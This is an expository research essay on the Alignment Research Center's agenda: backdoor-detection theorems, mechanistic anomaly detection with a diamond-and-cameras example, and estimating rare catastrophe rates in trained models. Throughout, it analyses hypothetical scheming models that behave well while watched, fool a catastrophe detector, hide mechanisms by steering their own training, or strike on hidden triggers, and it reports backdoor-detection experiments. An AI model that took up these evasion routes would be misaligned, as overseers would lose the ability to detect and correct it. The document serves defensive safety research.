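The winning method is to learn a new function from a small sample of the given function's answers and use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the inputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the given function. When d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the proof limits the error to about 1.5 percent. But if ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs whose answers are independent of one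 another and change just one, so the defender can't detect the change from the other answers.

This seems encouraging for alignment, because training would probably remove misbehavior that occurred on more than about 1/d of a deceptive model's training inputs. But ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives reasons to doubt that the method would transfer. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, so it is not random. Learning a new model from scratch could also reproduce the deception.

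An efficient defender can win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in the class. For general circuits, though, Christiano and colleagues proved that if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance. In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The backdoored version differs only at the trigger. The defender cannot work out the correct output there, and the obfuscation hides the change to the code.

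The theorem rules out any efficient method that can explain every circuit from its finished form well enough to reveal when the circuit is treating an input abnormally, because a defender could use such a method to win the game. It does not rule out methods that work only on the networks developers train.

Christiano and colleagues found a fast defense for decision trees, which check one input bit at a time until they reach an answer. The defense applies when all inputs are equally likely, and it flags any input that requires unusually many checks. An answer reached after k checks covers a share 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs, so an attacker can change the answer at x* while affecting very few other inputs only if x* requires many checks in f or f*. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 requires more than 20 checks. A random trigger therefore almost certainly requires few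 checks in the original tree f, so f* must be the tree that requires many. If ε is below about one in a trillion, a limit of 20 checks is enough to detect the backdoor.

This defense takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it examines how the tree computes its output. They think such a defense is more likely to transfer to deception, since it might detect the mechanism by which a model infers that it is in training.

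A backdoor's mechanism can be hard to see even without cryptography. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate looks normal on its own, because each possible combination of the gate's inputs occurs at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. A mechanistic defense may therefore have to rewrite a computation before analyzing it.

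### Recording structure during training

ARC responds to obfuscation by pointing out that developers can watch the whole training process, so they do not have to work from the finished weights alone. In the backdoor theorem, a defender with the secret key could calculate the correct answer at the trigger and see that the attacker had changed it. ARC compares the record of training to that key, which is why the train-and-explain version of the MSP gives the explaining algorithm the same random seed as the training algorithm.

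Winer, in an article for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as hiding everything except a program's input-output behavior. That description fits the ideal form of obfuscation, which Barak and coauthors showed to be impossible in general. iO is weaker, but the backdoor theorem shows that it is enough to cause trouble. Winer considers it necessary to monitor training so that estimates hold up against an adversarial model. ARC would add to its advice whenever the model learned something, such as a fact about chemistry or a rule of thumb for playing Go. If the model's harmful plan used chemistry that no human knew, the advice would contain that chemistry too, and the estimate of catastrophe could take it into account.

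ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that a search might be able to update the explanation as fast as training changes the model. Suppose training tries small random changes to the model and keeps the ones that help. If each change it keeps requires an equally small change to the explanation, a similar search should find the change to the explanation in about the same time.

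However, an explanation can be larger than the rules it explains. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, take about 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in its behavior might come from a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears often, so a search that uses as much compute as the simulation should also find it. The general form of this claim is essentially Christiano's second bet, and it remains unproven.

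Ordinary training probably does not produce anything like the circuit in the backdoor theorem, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient descent keeps changes that improve performance, and hiding how a computation works does not usually improve it. Provably secure obfuscation would also make a network far too slow to use. ARC worries more about obfuscation in a looser sense, since most trained networks are still largely opaque to researchers. This opacity is only weak evidence of obfuscation, because a network that people cannot read might still be easy to analyze with the right algorithm, though nobody has such an algorithm yet.

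Even a full training record might not help in practice. The key in the theorem is a short string that the defender knows how to use. A training record contains every change to every weight, and nobody has shown how to extract the equivalent of a key from it. To model watching training, ARC has proposed studying a version of the backdoor game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation.

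The training record may also begin too late. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Matolcsi imagines that ARC perfects its method and takes it to an AI company that no longer trains models from scratch but keeps refining a base model from 2024. Matolcsi thought ARC would agree that this could be fatal to its plans unless the company was willing to start again. A similar problem arises if a developer trains a model to imitate another one whose training nobody recorded.

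The train-and-explain conjecture has a related gap because it allows a different explaining algorithm for each training algorithm. If someone put an obfuscated component into the training code, an explaining algorithm with the key built in could satisfy the conjecture, even though the developers might have no way to write that algorithm.

A model that influences its own training would be even harder to follow. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on its own outputs, so a capable model might choose outputs that lead training to build a hidden mechanism into its weights. The record would include any internal computations the model used to plan how to hide this mechanism, but the explaining algorithm would have to understand the model well enough to interpret them. If its explanation had been complete up to that point, the algorithm could follow the plan as the model formed it.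 But if the explanation had already missed part of the model, the model could use that part to hide the next change, and the explanation might never become complete.

A model could also train a successor. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano wrote that ARC's approach does not guarantee that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the systems it builds. ARC would offer its methods to AIs that do research, as it does to human researchers, and those AIs would have to apply the methods to each new model from the start of training.

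## Whether explaining good training behavior exposes a new deceptive mechanism

Even a complete explanation of why a model's outputs looked good in training would not be enough for developers to know when the model is deceiving them. ARC proposes to use the explanation for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags an input when the model's output looks good for a different reason than it did in training. A MAD system only has to detect that the usual reason no longer applies, so it doesn't need a description of deception.

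### The diamond and the cameras

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. Several cameras film the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a security plan. But under some plans the diamond will only appear safe, for example because a thief will replace it with a fake. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, which here includes whether the diamond is still in the vault.

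ARC's method has four steps:

1. Collect training cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe in these cases.
3. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe under a new plan, check how much of that prediction π accounts for.
4. Flag the plan if π does not account for the prediction.

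A picture of a safe diamond needs explaining because it is such a specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond, cameras at different angles have to agree, and the object has to stay the same from frame to frame. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reaches the cameras from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, that explanation fails even though the picture stays the same, because the atoms have been replaced. It would fail even if the fake were a perfect copy. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the theft was a huge disturbance engineered to leave no trace.

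MAD looks for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves are ordinary. Standard anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, which the model may still process in the usual way. ARC writes f(x) for some measure of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears, and E[f] for its average in training. For a new input x*, a MAD system estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that made f vary in training.

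### Training against anomalies

Neyman and colleagues want MAD for a specific purpose. In their plan for adversarial training, a model M that was smarter than the catastrophe detector C could learn to fool it. They would first make C so robust that M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then explain why C usually outputs 0 in training, and use the explanation to build an anomaly detector A. A(x) is 1 if C outputs 0 on M(x) for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Training would adjust M to minimize

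E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

instead of the average of C(M(x)). For example, if a million inputs produce 3 detected catastrophes and 40 anomalies, the new average is 43 in a million. Training against C alone would ignore the 40 anomalies, which might include the catastrophes that M had hidden best.

This objective penalizes a harmless anomaly as heavily as a harmful one, so M would also learn to avoid good new methods. And if A missed some kinds of anomaly, training might push M toward those kinds.

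### Leaving out the rare reasons

In practice a diamond can appear safe for many reasons, and a few training cases may involve unnoticed tampering. ARC therefore picks a small number ε that is larger than the share of training cases that involve tampering. It calls part of an explanation "plausibly good" if that part alone accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases in which the diamond appeared safe. A new plan is suspicious if some plausibly good part of the explanation does not cover it.

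The table shows how this works for made-up shares and an ε of 0.1 percent.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Flagged on a new input? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No |
| A locked door stops the thief | 4.95% | No |
| A steel shutter stops the thief | 0.04% | Yes |
| The thief fools the cameras | 0.01% | Yes |

An explanation that leaves out the fooled cameras still covers 99.99 percent of cases, so it is plausibly good and the rule flags camera tampering. Leaving out the locked door instead reduces coverage to 95.05 percent, so the rule has to keep the door in the explanation. When the reasons don't overlap, as here, the rule flags any reason with a share of ε or less, without the owner having to say which reasons are bad.

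The rule works only if the explanation comes in natural pieces, like the terms of a sum. If we could leave out any handful of cases, we could always leave out those that resemble the new input, and the rule would flag every input. ARC expects real explanations to be messier than a list of separate reasons, but in 2022 it was optimistic about extending the rule to them.

### A routine that was dormant in training

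MAD is most promising for a model with a deceptive routine that does nothing until a trigger appears. The routine produced none of the good-looking outputs in training, so it plays no part in explaining them. When the trigger activates the routine and it produces an output that fools the catastrophe detector, the explanation of the training outputs should not account for the new one, and the system should flag it.

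Backdoors are an artificial version of this case. ARC recommended them as a test because researchers can plant one and check whether a detector flags it. The detector sees the triggering input, which ARC expects to make the task far easier than finding a backdoor without that input. An attacker who uses cryptographic obfuscation can still defeat every efficient detector.

Success also depends on how specific the explanation is, because one as general as "the model is good at its job" would cover the deceptive output as well as the honest ones. Someone also has to act on the alarm, and ARC would do so by shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged input. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be disastrous, or if nobody can judge the flagged output.

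### A model that behaved well because it was being watched

The outcome is less clear if deception was already the reason for good behavior in training. ARC imagines a video-prediction model whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion that would make more paperclips.

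The same parts of the model produce both the honest and the false predictions, but ARC hopes that the mechanisms differ. In training, the model always decides to report its beliefs about the videos, so its predictions change when those beliefs change. During the rebellion, its predictions depend on what would help the rebellion succeed, so an explanation based on the model's beliefs about the videos would not account for the false predictions.

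In 2025, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi questioned whether explaining a model's good behavior in training would expose a new deceptive mechanism. A scheming model always does whatever it expects will gain it power in the long run, so when it betrays its developers, it arguably does so for the same reason it behaved well in training. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training, in which case even the betrayal would not be entirely new.

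ARC and Matolcsi describe the same model at different levels. "The model reports what it believes" explains the training behavior but not the betrayal. "The model chooses whatever output best serves its goal" explains both, but under ARC's rule it would count as a single reason with a share of 100 percent, so the rule could never leave it out. The explanation could flag the betrayal only if it treated "honesty serves the goal" and "dishonesty serves the goal" as separate reasons. The second had a share of zero in training, so the rule could drop it. ARC has no procedure that guarantees this split, and there may be no natural place to make it in a planner that works out its best move afresh each time.

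A more complete explanation could even make matters worse. ARC wants to explain everything about why the model performs well, which for this model includes the planning behind its honesty. The more of that planning the explanation contains, the better it also explains the betrayal. The deception is then visible in the explanation, but testing for unusual reasons is the wrong way to find it. An algorithm would instead have to use the explanation to predict what the model will do once it believes nobody is watching, which amounts to estimating the probability of catastrophe directly.

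### Harmless surprises

The steel shutter in the table protects the diamond, but the rule flags it because it was rare in training. ARC gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion and the model has a billion equally important reasons to expect objects to stay where they are. Each reason is then as rare as tampering is allowed to be, so the rule can flag any of them. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, because developers could make ε smaller or have the AI choose plans so that the mix of reasons resembles the mix in training.

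False alarms are a more serious problem when the world changes after training. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, then stopping a thief is a new reason for the diamond to be safe, and the rule may flag a clever defense as well as a fooled camera. Matolcsi imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond falls back into place, but it's hard to say whether it stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi expected alarms whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. Without a working algorithm, neither side could show it was right. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most.

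False alarms matter less if people can review every flagged output. But a service that answers a billion queries a day and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand would produce a million cases to review each day.

ARC's 2022 answer was to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defense, the safe diamond causes both readings, whereas a thief who fools the sensors has to fake each reading separately. On a new input, ARC would look for the part of the explanation that accounts for each reading but for as little as possible of their agreement. If the defense succeeded, anything that explains both readings also explains why they agree, because both depend on the diamond being safe. If a thief tampered with the sensors, what the thief did to each one explains its reading without explaining the agreement, so this test flags only the tampering.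 ARC thought this plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but it put the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

Matolcsi describes a related proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. A plan is suspicious if deleting some of its steps makes the predicted pictures contradict each other. For example, if we delete half the steps of a plan to fool the cameras, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. With half its steps deleted, an honest plan may let the thief get away with the diamond, but the cameras will all show that it is gone.

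Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several objections. A plan with 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to check, though an efficient search might get around this. An AI could also hire someone to do all the tampering, and deleting that one step would leave a consistent picture. An honest AI might be defending the cameras against a thief. Deleting half of its defenses would let the thief fool half the cameras, and the test would flag the honest plan. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution. It hoped to handle the hired accomplice by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. For example, deleting "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest plan has no obvious effect on whether the cameras agree.

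### Primes and their impostors

So far we have assumed that if two reasons differ, an efficient algorithm can determine which one applies. In late 2022 Christiano tested this assumption on a problem from number theory. Fermat's primality test takes a number n, picks a random number a below n, and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail when the test is repeated. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves remainder 8 rather than 2 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

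A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the same test for different reasons, much as a camera can show a diamond either because the diamond is there or because the image is faked.

Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tests random numbers will rarely mistake a Carmichael number for a prime. The mistake is much easier to make when searching for a number that also meets another condition. For example, every multiple of 3 above 3 that always passes the Fermat test is a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans that look good on camera and also meet some demanding condition could end up with a plan that involves tampering.

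In this case an efficient algorithm can distinguish the two. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves remainder 1, so 561 cannot be prime. The Miller–Rabin test searches for remainders like 67. Christiano did not know of any pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that efficient algorithms fail to distinguish.

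Christiano was still skeptical that this always holds. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found, in the 1970s, efficient tests that identify Carmichael numbers as composite, and Fermat's test doesn't obviously lead to the better ones. Training might likewise produce a model that predicts the camera images well without producing anything that can recognize tampering. He gave about a 20 percent chance that some exact version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

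If the claim is false, other approaches to alignment also face a problem, because no method of interpreting a network can efficiently reveal a distinction that no efficient algorithm can draw. Christiano notes that such a model would, in a sense, not know whether it was tampering with the cameras. One of his fallback ideas is to make the cameras so secure that fooling them is harder than guarding the diamond. He dislikes relying on this, because the most capable systems might then be ones that would tamper if the defenses were weaker.

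An exact definition of an anomaly might not be enough either. ARC often studied a simpler problem, safe distillation, in which developers have a slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U. An anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from the one T would give. The detector has to be about as fast as U, so it can't run T. In Matolcsi's chess example, T searches through every possible continuation and U is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi sees no hope of matching U's internal activity to parts of T's enormous search, and therefore no way to notice when U plays a bad move on purpose.

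### Experiments with planted anomalies

ARC suggested several small test problems that resemble the diamond. In one, two sensors sit on a 100 × 100 grid in the Game of Life. When they fire 200 steps apart in training, the cause is always a single moving pattern, called a glider, traveling from one to the other. The detector has to notice when two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing. The main experiments since then have used simpler anomalies that researchers planted, and detectors that compare statistics instead of checking an explanation.

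Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions as well as they could if the prompt contained "Alice" or one of 15 similar names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained "Bob" or one of 15 others. The detectors learned what normal activity looks like from easy questions with four Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with unfamiliar names. In an earlier version with only two names, a detector could succeed just by recognizing "Alice". Adding names made detection harder on most of the tasks.

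The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Its scores were similar (0.926 and 0.806) when the faulty rule happened to give the same answer as correct reasoning. These cases are the most relevant to MAD because only the reason behind the answer differs.

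However, this detector also used the unlabeled test prompts, including the anomalies, so its scores do not show that it could catch the first anomaly of a new kind. Detectors that used only normal examples did somewhat worse. On Llama, average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to guessing. Even 0.936 is low for safety purposes. If the values a detector assigned to normal and anomalous prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score would catch only about 43 percent of anomalies while flagging 1 percent of normal prompts. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low.

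Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results by looking at the weights instead of the internal activity, which an attacker can disguise. Their method makes many small random changes to a trained network's weights. After each change, it measures the network's error on a small set of trusted examples and how far its answer on the suspicious input has moved from the original. If the same mechanism produces the network's answers in both cases, the two measurements should rise and fall together, so the method flags the input as anomalous when the correlation is weak.

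In tests on image models with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a measure of how well a defense works, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models with several kinds of backdoor, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even when an attacker had trained the model to make its internal activity look normal.

This is good evidence that MAD can catch the kind of dormant routine attackers plant today, but little evidence that it can catch a model that behaved well because it was being watched. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to depend on aspects of the weights that can change without affecting normal behavior, since ordinary tests would otherwise expose it. A schemer's good and bad behavior could come from the same planning, so a change to the weights behind that planning would affect both. The method also needs trusted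 examples on which the model uses its normal mechanisms, and for a schemer those examples would already involve deception. It doesn't solve the problem of harmless surprises either, because early results suggest that it also flags images that are merely unlike the training data.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and similar methods can identify which learned features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms in the weights are active. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) requires the latter. Progress on MAD would mainly require better ways to divide a network into mechanisms, without having to understand what each one does.

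### A hope without a conjecture

In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its plan into three steps: define explanations, find them, and check whether a particular output occurs because of a particular explanation. It expected significant progress on the first and third within six months and considered the second the main technical risk. The third step, MAD, has been much harder than ARC expected. In ARC's 2026 overview, Michael Winer says that nobody has turned the hope behind MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He cannot say how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many there remain optimistic that it is possible.

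MAD is therefore even less developed than the matching sampling principle, which has an exact inequality and only one undefined term. MAD's undefined terms include "reason", "usual" and "because". One independent proposal, *MAD Agenda*, aims to provide concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress, but its author was still defining the problems.

ARC has mostly put MAD aside while it tries to understand why models perform well at all. Christiano said in 2026 that finding explanations would probably be the main bottleneck, so ARC had recently spent little time on how to use them for MAD. Winer lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan, but thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Without MAD, ARC still needs another way to stop a smart model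 from fooling the catastrophe detector.

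## Reducing undetected deception to a violated conjecture

Without MAD, developers could still use an explanation to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. A cryptographer would want a theorem that if a trained model causes catastrophes and the estimator misses them, some explanation conjecture is false. Anyone who trained such a model would then have a counterexample to that conjecture, just as anyone who can forge Rabin's signatures can factor N.

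### The ingredients

The theorem needs five ingredients:

- A catastrophe detector C, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. ARC assumes that C is too slow to check every output after deployment, since developers could otherwise just block whatever it flagged.
- A distribution D over inputs. If the model makes random choices as it writes, D includes the random bits behind them.
- A training procedure T, which turns a random seed s into a model. Let pₛ be the model's catastrophe rate, meaning the chance that C outputs 1 on a random input from D.
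- An estimator G, together with an explaining algorithm E that gives it advice. G has as much time as m runs of the model and the detector would take.
- A conjecture about how accurate G is.

The matching sampling principle (MSP) says only that some estimator works, so if one estimator misses a catastrophe, the MSP could still be true of another. The theorem therefore has to assume that a particular G and E satisfy the MSP's error bound for T. Because C outputs only 0 or 1, its variance is pₛ(1 − pₛ), and the bound becomes

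average of (Gₛ − pₛ)² ≤ (1/m) × average of pₛ(1 − pₛ),

where Gₛ is the estimate and both averages are over seeds. (The full MSP also averages over contexts.)

### An estimator that always answers zero

Suppose that every training run produces a model with the same catastrophe rate p. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², and the bound allows p(1 − p)/m. The estimator therefore satisfies the bound exactly when p ≤ 1/(m + 1), even though it ignores the model completely.

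For example, if p is 10⁻⁹ and m is 10⁶, answering zero gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousandth of the 10⁻¹⁵ that the bound allows. A sampler would almost certainly see no catastrophes in a million runs, so it would do no better.

The MSP requires the same G to work for every budget m, which rules out an estimator that always returns zero, since it fails once m is larger than 1/p. But this requirement doesn't help at a budget of a million runs. Given any G that satisfies the MSP, we can replace every estimate well below 1/m with zero. This adds at most a constant multiple of the error the bound allows, and the MSP permits running G longer by a constant factor to make up for it. The new estimator satisfies the MSP at every budget, yet with a million runs it will usually return zero for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe.

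With a larger budget, the theorem is true. Suppose that a share Q of training runs produce a model with catastrophe rate p, and that the rest produce harmless models. Suppose also that in a share q of all runs, the model is dangerous but G's estimate is below p/2. The average squared error is then more than qp²/4, while the bound allows at most Qp/m. If m is at least 4Q/(qp), these contradict each other, so the assumption about G and E is false.

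If G misses every dangerous model, q equals Q and the required budget is 4/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is four billion runs. Sampling that many runs would produce four catastrophes on average, so the reduction, though valid, catches nothing that sampling would miss.

The guarantee can even be weaker than sampling, because it covers the average training run and not every model. If G misses only one dangerous model in a thousand, the number of runs required rises to four trillion. Models that fail often weaken the guarantee further. Suppose one training run in 100 produces a model that fails 1 percent of the time, and one in ten produces a deceptive model that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹. The models that fail often raise the average variance so much that G could miss every deceptive model without violating the bound until m reached about 4 × 10¹⁵.

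### What structure would have to add

For rarer catastrophes, the theorem also has to assume that estimators will do far better than sampling on trained networks, as ARC hopes. It could assume, for example, that G is accurate to within a factor of two even for rates far below 1/m. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that one of ARC's most ambitious goals is to answer questions that are intractable for sampling.

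The example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions from Neyman and colleagues shows how much knowledge of structure could improve on sampling. All three conditions occur together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁸, but with a million runs the MSP allows a typical error of 10⁻¹², a million times that rate. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate their rates separately and multiply them. A million samples per condition would give only a rough estimate, because each condition has a 37 percent chance of never appearing. With 100 million samples per condition, the product would typically be within about 17 percent of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs to be as accurate.

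The entire gain comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. Suppose instead that the model classifies one input in a million as coming from deployment, and that this classification triggers all three conditions. Each condition is as rare as before, but the catastrophe rate is now 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the product of the three probabilities. Deception could easily work this way, so G would have to find the common cause in the model's weights.

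The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example of an estimator missing a common cause. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time does not keep track of how the network computed the first answer, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates the average output as 1/2.

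ARC argues in the same article that even quite inaccurate estimates can expose deception, because catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident, whereas a deceptive model will occasionally misjudge whether it is in training. If a benign model took catastrophic actions at a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ and a deceptive one at a rate of 10⁻⁹, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion could still distinguish them. With a million runs, the MSP does not guarantee even that, because it allows G to output zero for both.

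No efficient algorithm can be this accurate for every circuit unless P = NP, since it could then tell whether a circuit ever outputs 1. The Alignment Research Center therefore aims for estimates that use whatever information the training process used. It imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular 3CNF formula. If the formula has 400 random clauses, a random input satisfies each with probability 7/8, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of catastrophe is (7/8)⁴⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. This calculation doesn't require finding a satisfying input. If training selected the formula because it was unusually easy to satisfy, the estimate would be far too low, but E could have observed that selection and recorded it in the advice. E would have to observe training anyway for the theorem to hold, because the finished weights might be obfuscated.

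David Matolcsi doubts that this kind of estimation can work at all. In a 2025 essay, also called *Low probability estimation*, Matolcsi imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and asks how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with a threat to kill the user. Matolcsi thinks this probability is impossible to estimate reliably, because so many different unlikely stories could lead to that ending.

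ARC's usual reply was that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand this and still could not explain it. On one reading, a scheming model has some estimate of how likely it is to see its signal to strike, and the estimator should match that estimate. But extracting it is the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and Matolcsi doesn't see how estimating probabilities over a distribution would help.

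The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) success with random networks does not settle the matter, because ARC expects trained networks to be much more difficult (*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, 2026).

### A detector that the model can fool

The theorem concerns only outputs that C flags. A model that always fools C has a catastrophe rate of zero by this definition, so an estimate of zero is correct.

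ARC's default plan for C is a weaker AI model that developers trust. This model would have more time than the stronger one, could question it about each part of a proposed action, could run its own experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. C would not have to be reliable. In the diamond example, ARC suggests that even a skilled thief might get caught once in a trillion attempts, and that a good enough estimator could use this tiny probability as a warning. But the estimator would have no such warning if C had no chance of recognizing some catastrophic action and the stronger model could identify that action. ARC proposes anomaly detection to address this problem.

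C might also classify some harmless outputs as catastrophic, just as carefully chosen images can make an image classifier give almost any wrong answer. If benign models produced such outputs more often than deceptive models revealed their deception, the estimate could not distinguish benign models from deceptive ones.

In the online discussion of the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture, one commenter doubted that any single output would be catastrophic, because a harmful model might do its damage through thousands of outputs that each did little harm. Part of the solution is to count a long series of interactions as one output. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton agreed that an estimator would have to handle long interactions, including any programs the model runs during them, and said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

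### Inputs that are hard to specify

Even with a perfect detector, the estimate is only as informative as the distribution D. Hilton gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but the model would probably notice inconsistencies. With a good estimator, they would need only a distribution that included some convincing articles. For example, they could randomly fill in the president's name and other details they could not predict. The estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail and together trigger the misbehavior, even if nobody knew what would activate them.

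Matolcsi expects it to be very hard to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which a model might misbehave. Random guessing would also almost never find some triggers. For example, a model might behave well until its input contained the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit challenge number. If testers filled in random primes of the right size, each guess would have about a 1 in 10³⁰⁵ chance of being a factor. Even a perfect estimate of the misbehavior rate would then be far too small to affect training.

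Neyman and colleagues want D to include distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from, such as a distribution over inputs that contain the correct factors. Hilton similarly suggests describing some distributions only by a condition that their inputs meet. The MSP guarantees little in such cases, because it limits the estimator's running time to a multiple of the time it takes to generate an input and run the model on it. If generating an input requires factoring RSA-2048, the estimator is allowed that much time too.

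Predicting the catastrophe rate after deployment requires knowing what people will ask. In an example from Matolcsi's essay, a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, treating the properties as independent gives an estimated rate of 8 × 10⁻¹². But if 1 percent of the extremely untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the rate would be 250,000 times higher, and the sample would probably still contain no prompt with all three. The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so analyzing the model's weights might not reveal it.

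### Training against the estimate

ARC plans to use G's estimate as a training signal. An adversary would adjust D to raise the estimate, while training would adjust the model to lower it. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* explains, this generalizes ordinary adversarial training, in which an adversary has to find specific bad inputs. Training on the estimate could remove a catastrophic behavior before anyone had found an input that caused it. But if G's estimate is already zero, training can't lower it further.

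Training can lower the estimate by making the model safer or by making G underestimate the danger. Even selecting among trained models can favor underestimates. If developers train a thousand models and deploy the one with the lowest estimate, the squared error for that model could be a thousand times the average that the MSP limits. For this reason, Matolcsi warns that training against an unreliable estimate would be dangerous.

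The "train and explain" version of the MSP addresses part of this problem, because it conjectures that every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm. Training a thousand models and keeping the one with the lowest estimate is itself a training algorithm, and so is adversarial training against G, or training models and discarding the clumsy ones after ordinary tests. If the conjecture holds, there is a new explaining algorithm for each of these procedures, and its guarantee applies to the models that developers would deploy.

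However, developers who trained against advice from the old explaining algorithm would need a new one for the final check. If they then used the result of that check to train the model further, they would change the training procedure again and need another explaining algorithm. This process might never end, and the running time could also grow quickly. Suppose that each explaining algorithm takes ten times as long as the training it explains, and that each new training procedure includes the previous explaining algorithm. By the third explaining algorithm, the total running time is more than 1,300 times that of the original training.

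The clause also applies to a single model, but the explaining algorithm it guarantees may be one that developers could not write without already knowing the model's catastrophe rate. A procedure that ignores its seed and always produces the same model counts as a training algorithm, so the average error over seeds is the error for that model. The conjecture lets the explaining algorithm depend on the procedure, so the algorithm could have the rate written into it.

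The clause does not help when catastrophes are rarer than 1/m, when the detector is fooled, or when the trigger is missing from D. In each case, G can satisfy the error bound and still miss the danger.

### Where the no-coincidence conjecture stops

Unlike the MSP, the no-coincidence conjecture has no undefined terms. We can base the theorem on it by starting with the claim that a model never triggers C. This is a coNP claim, so the Alignment Research Center's reduction can translate it into a reversible circuit R that has property P exactly when the claim is true. If the model never triggers C, then R has P, and the conjecture implies that some advice makes the verifier V accept R.

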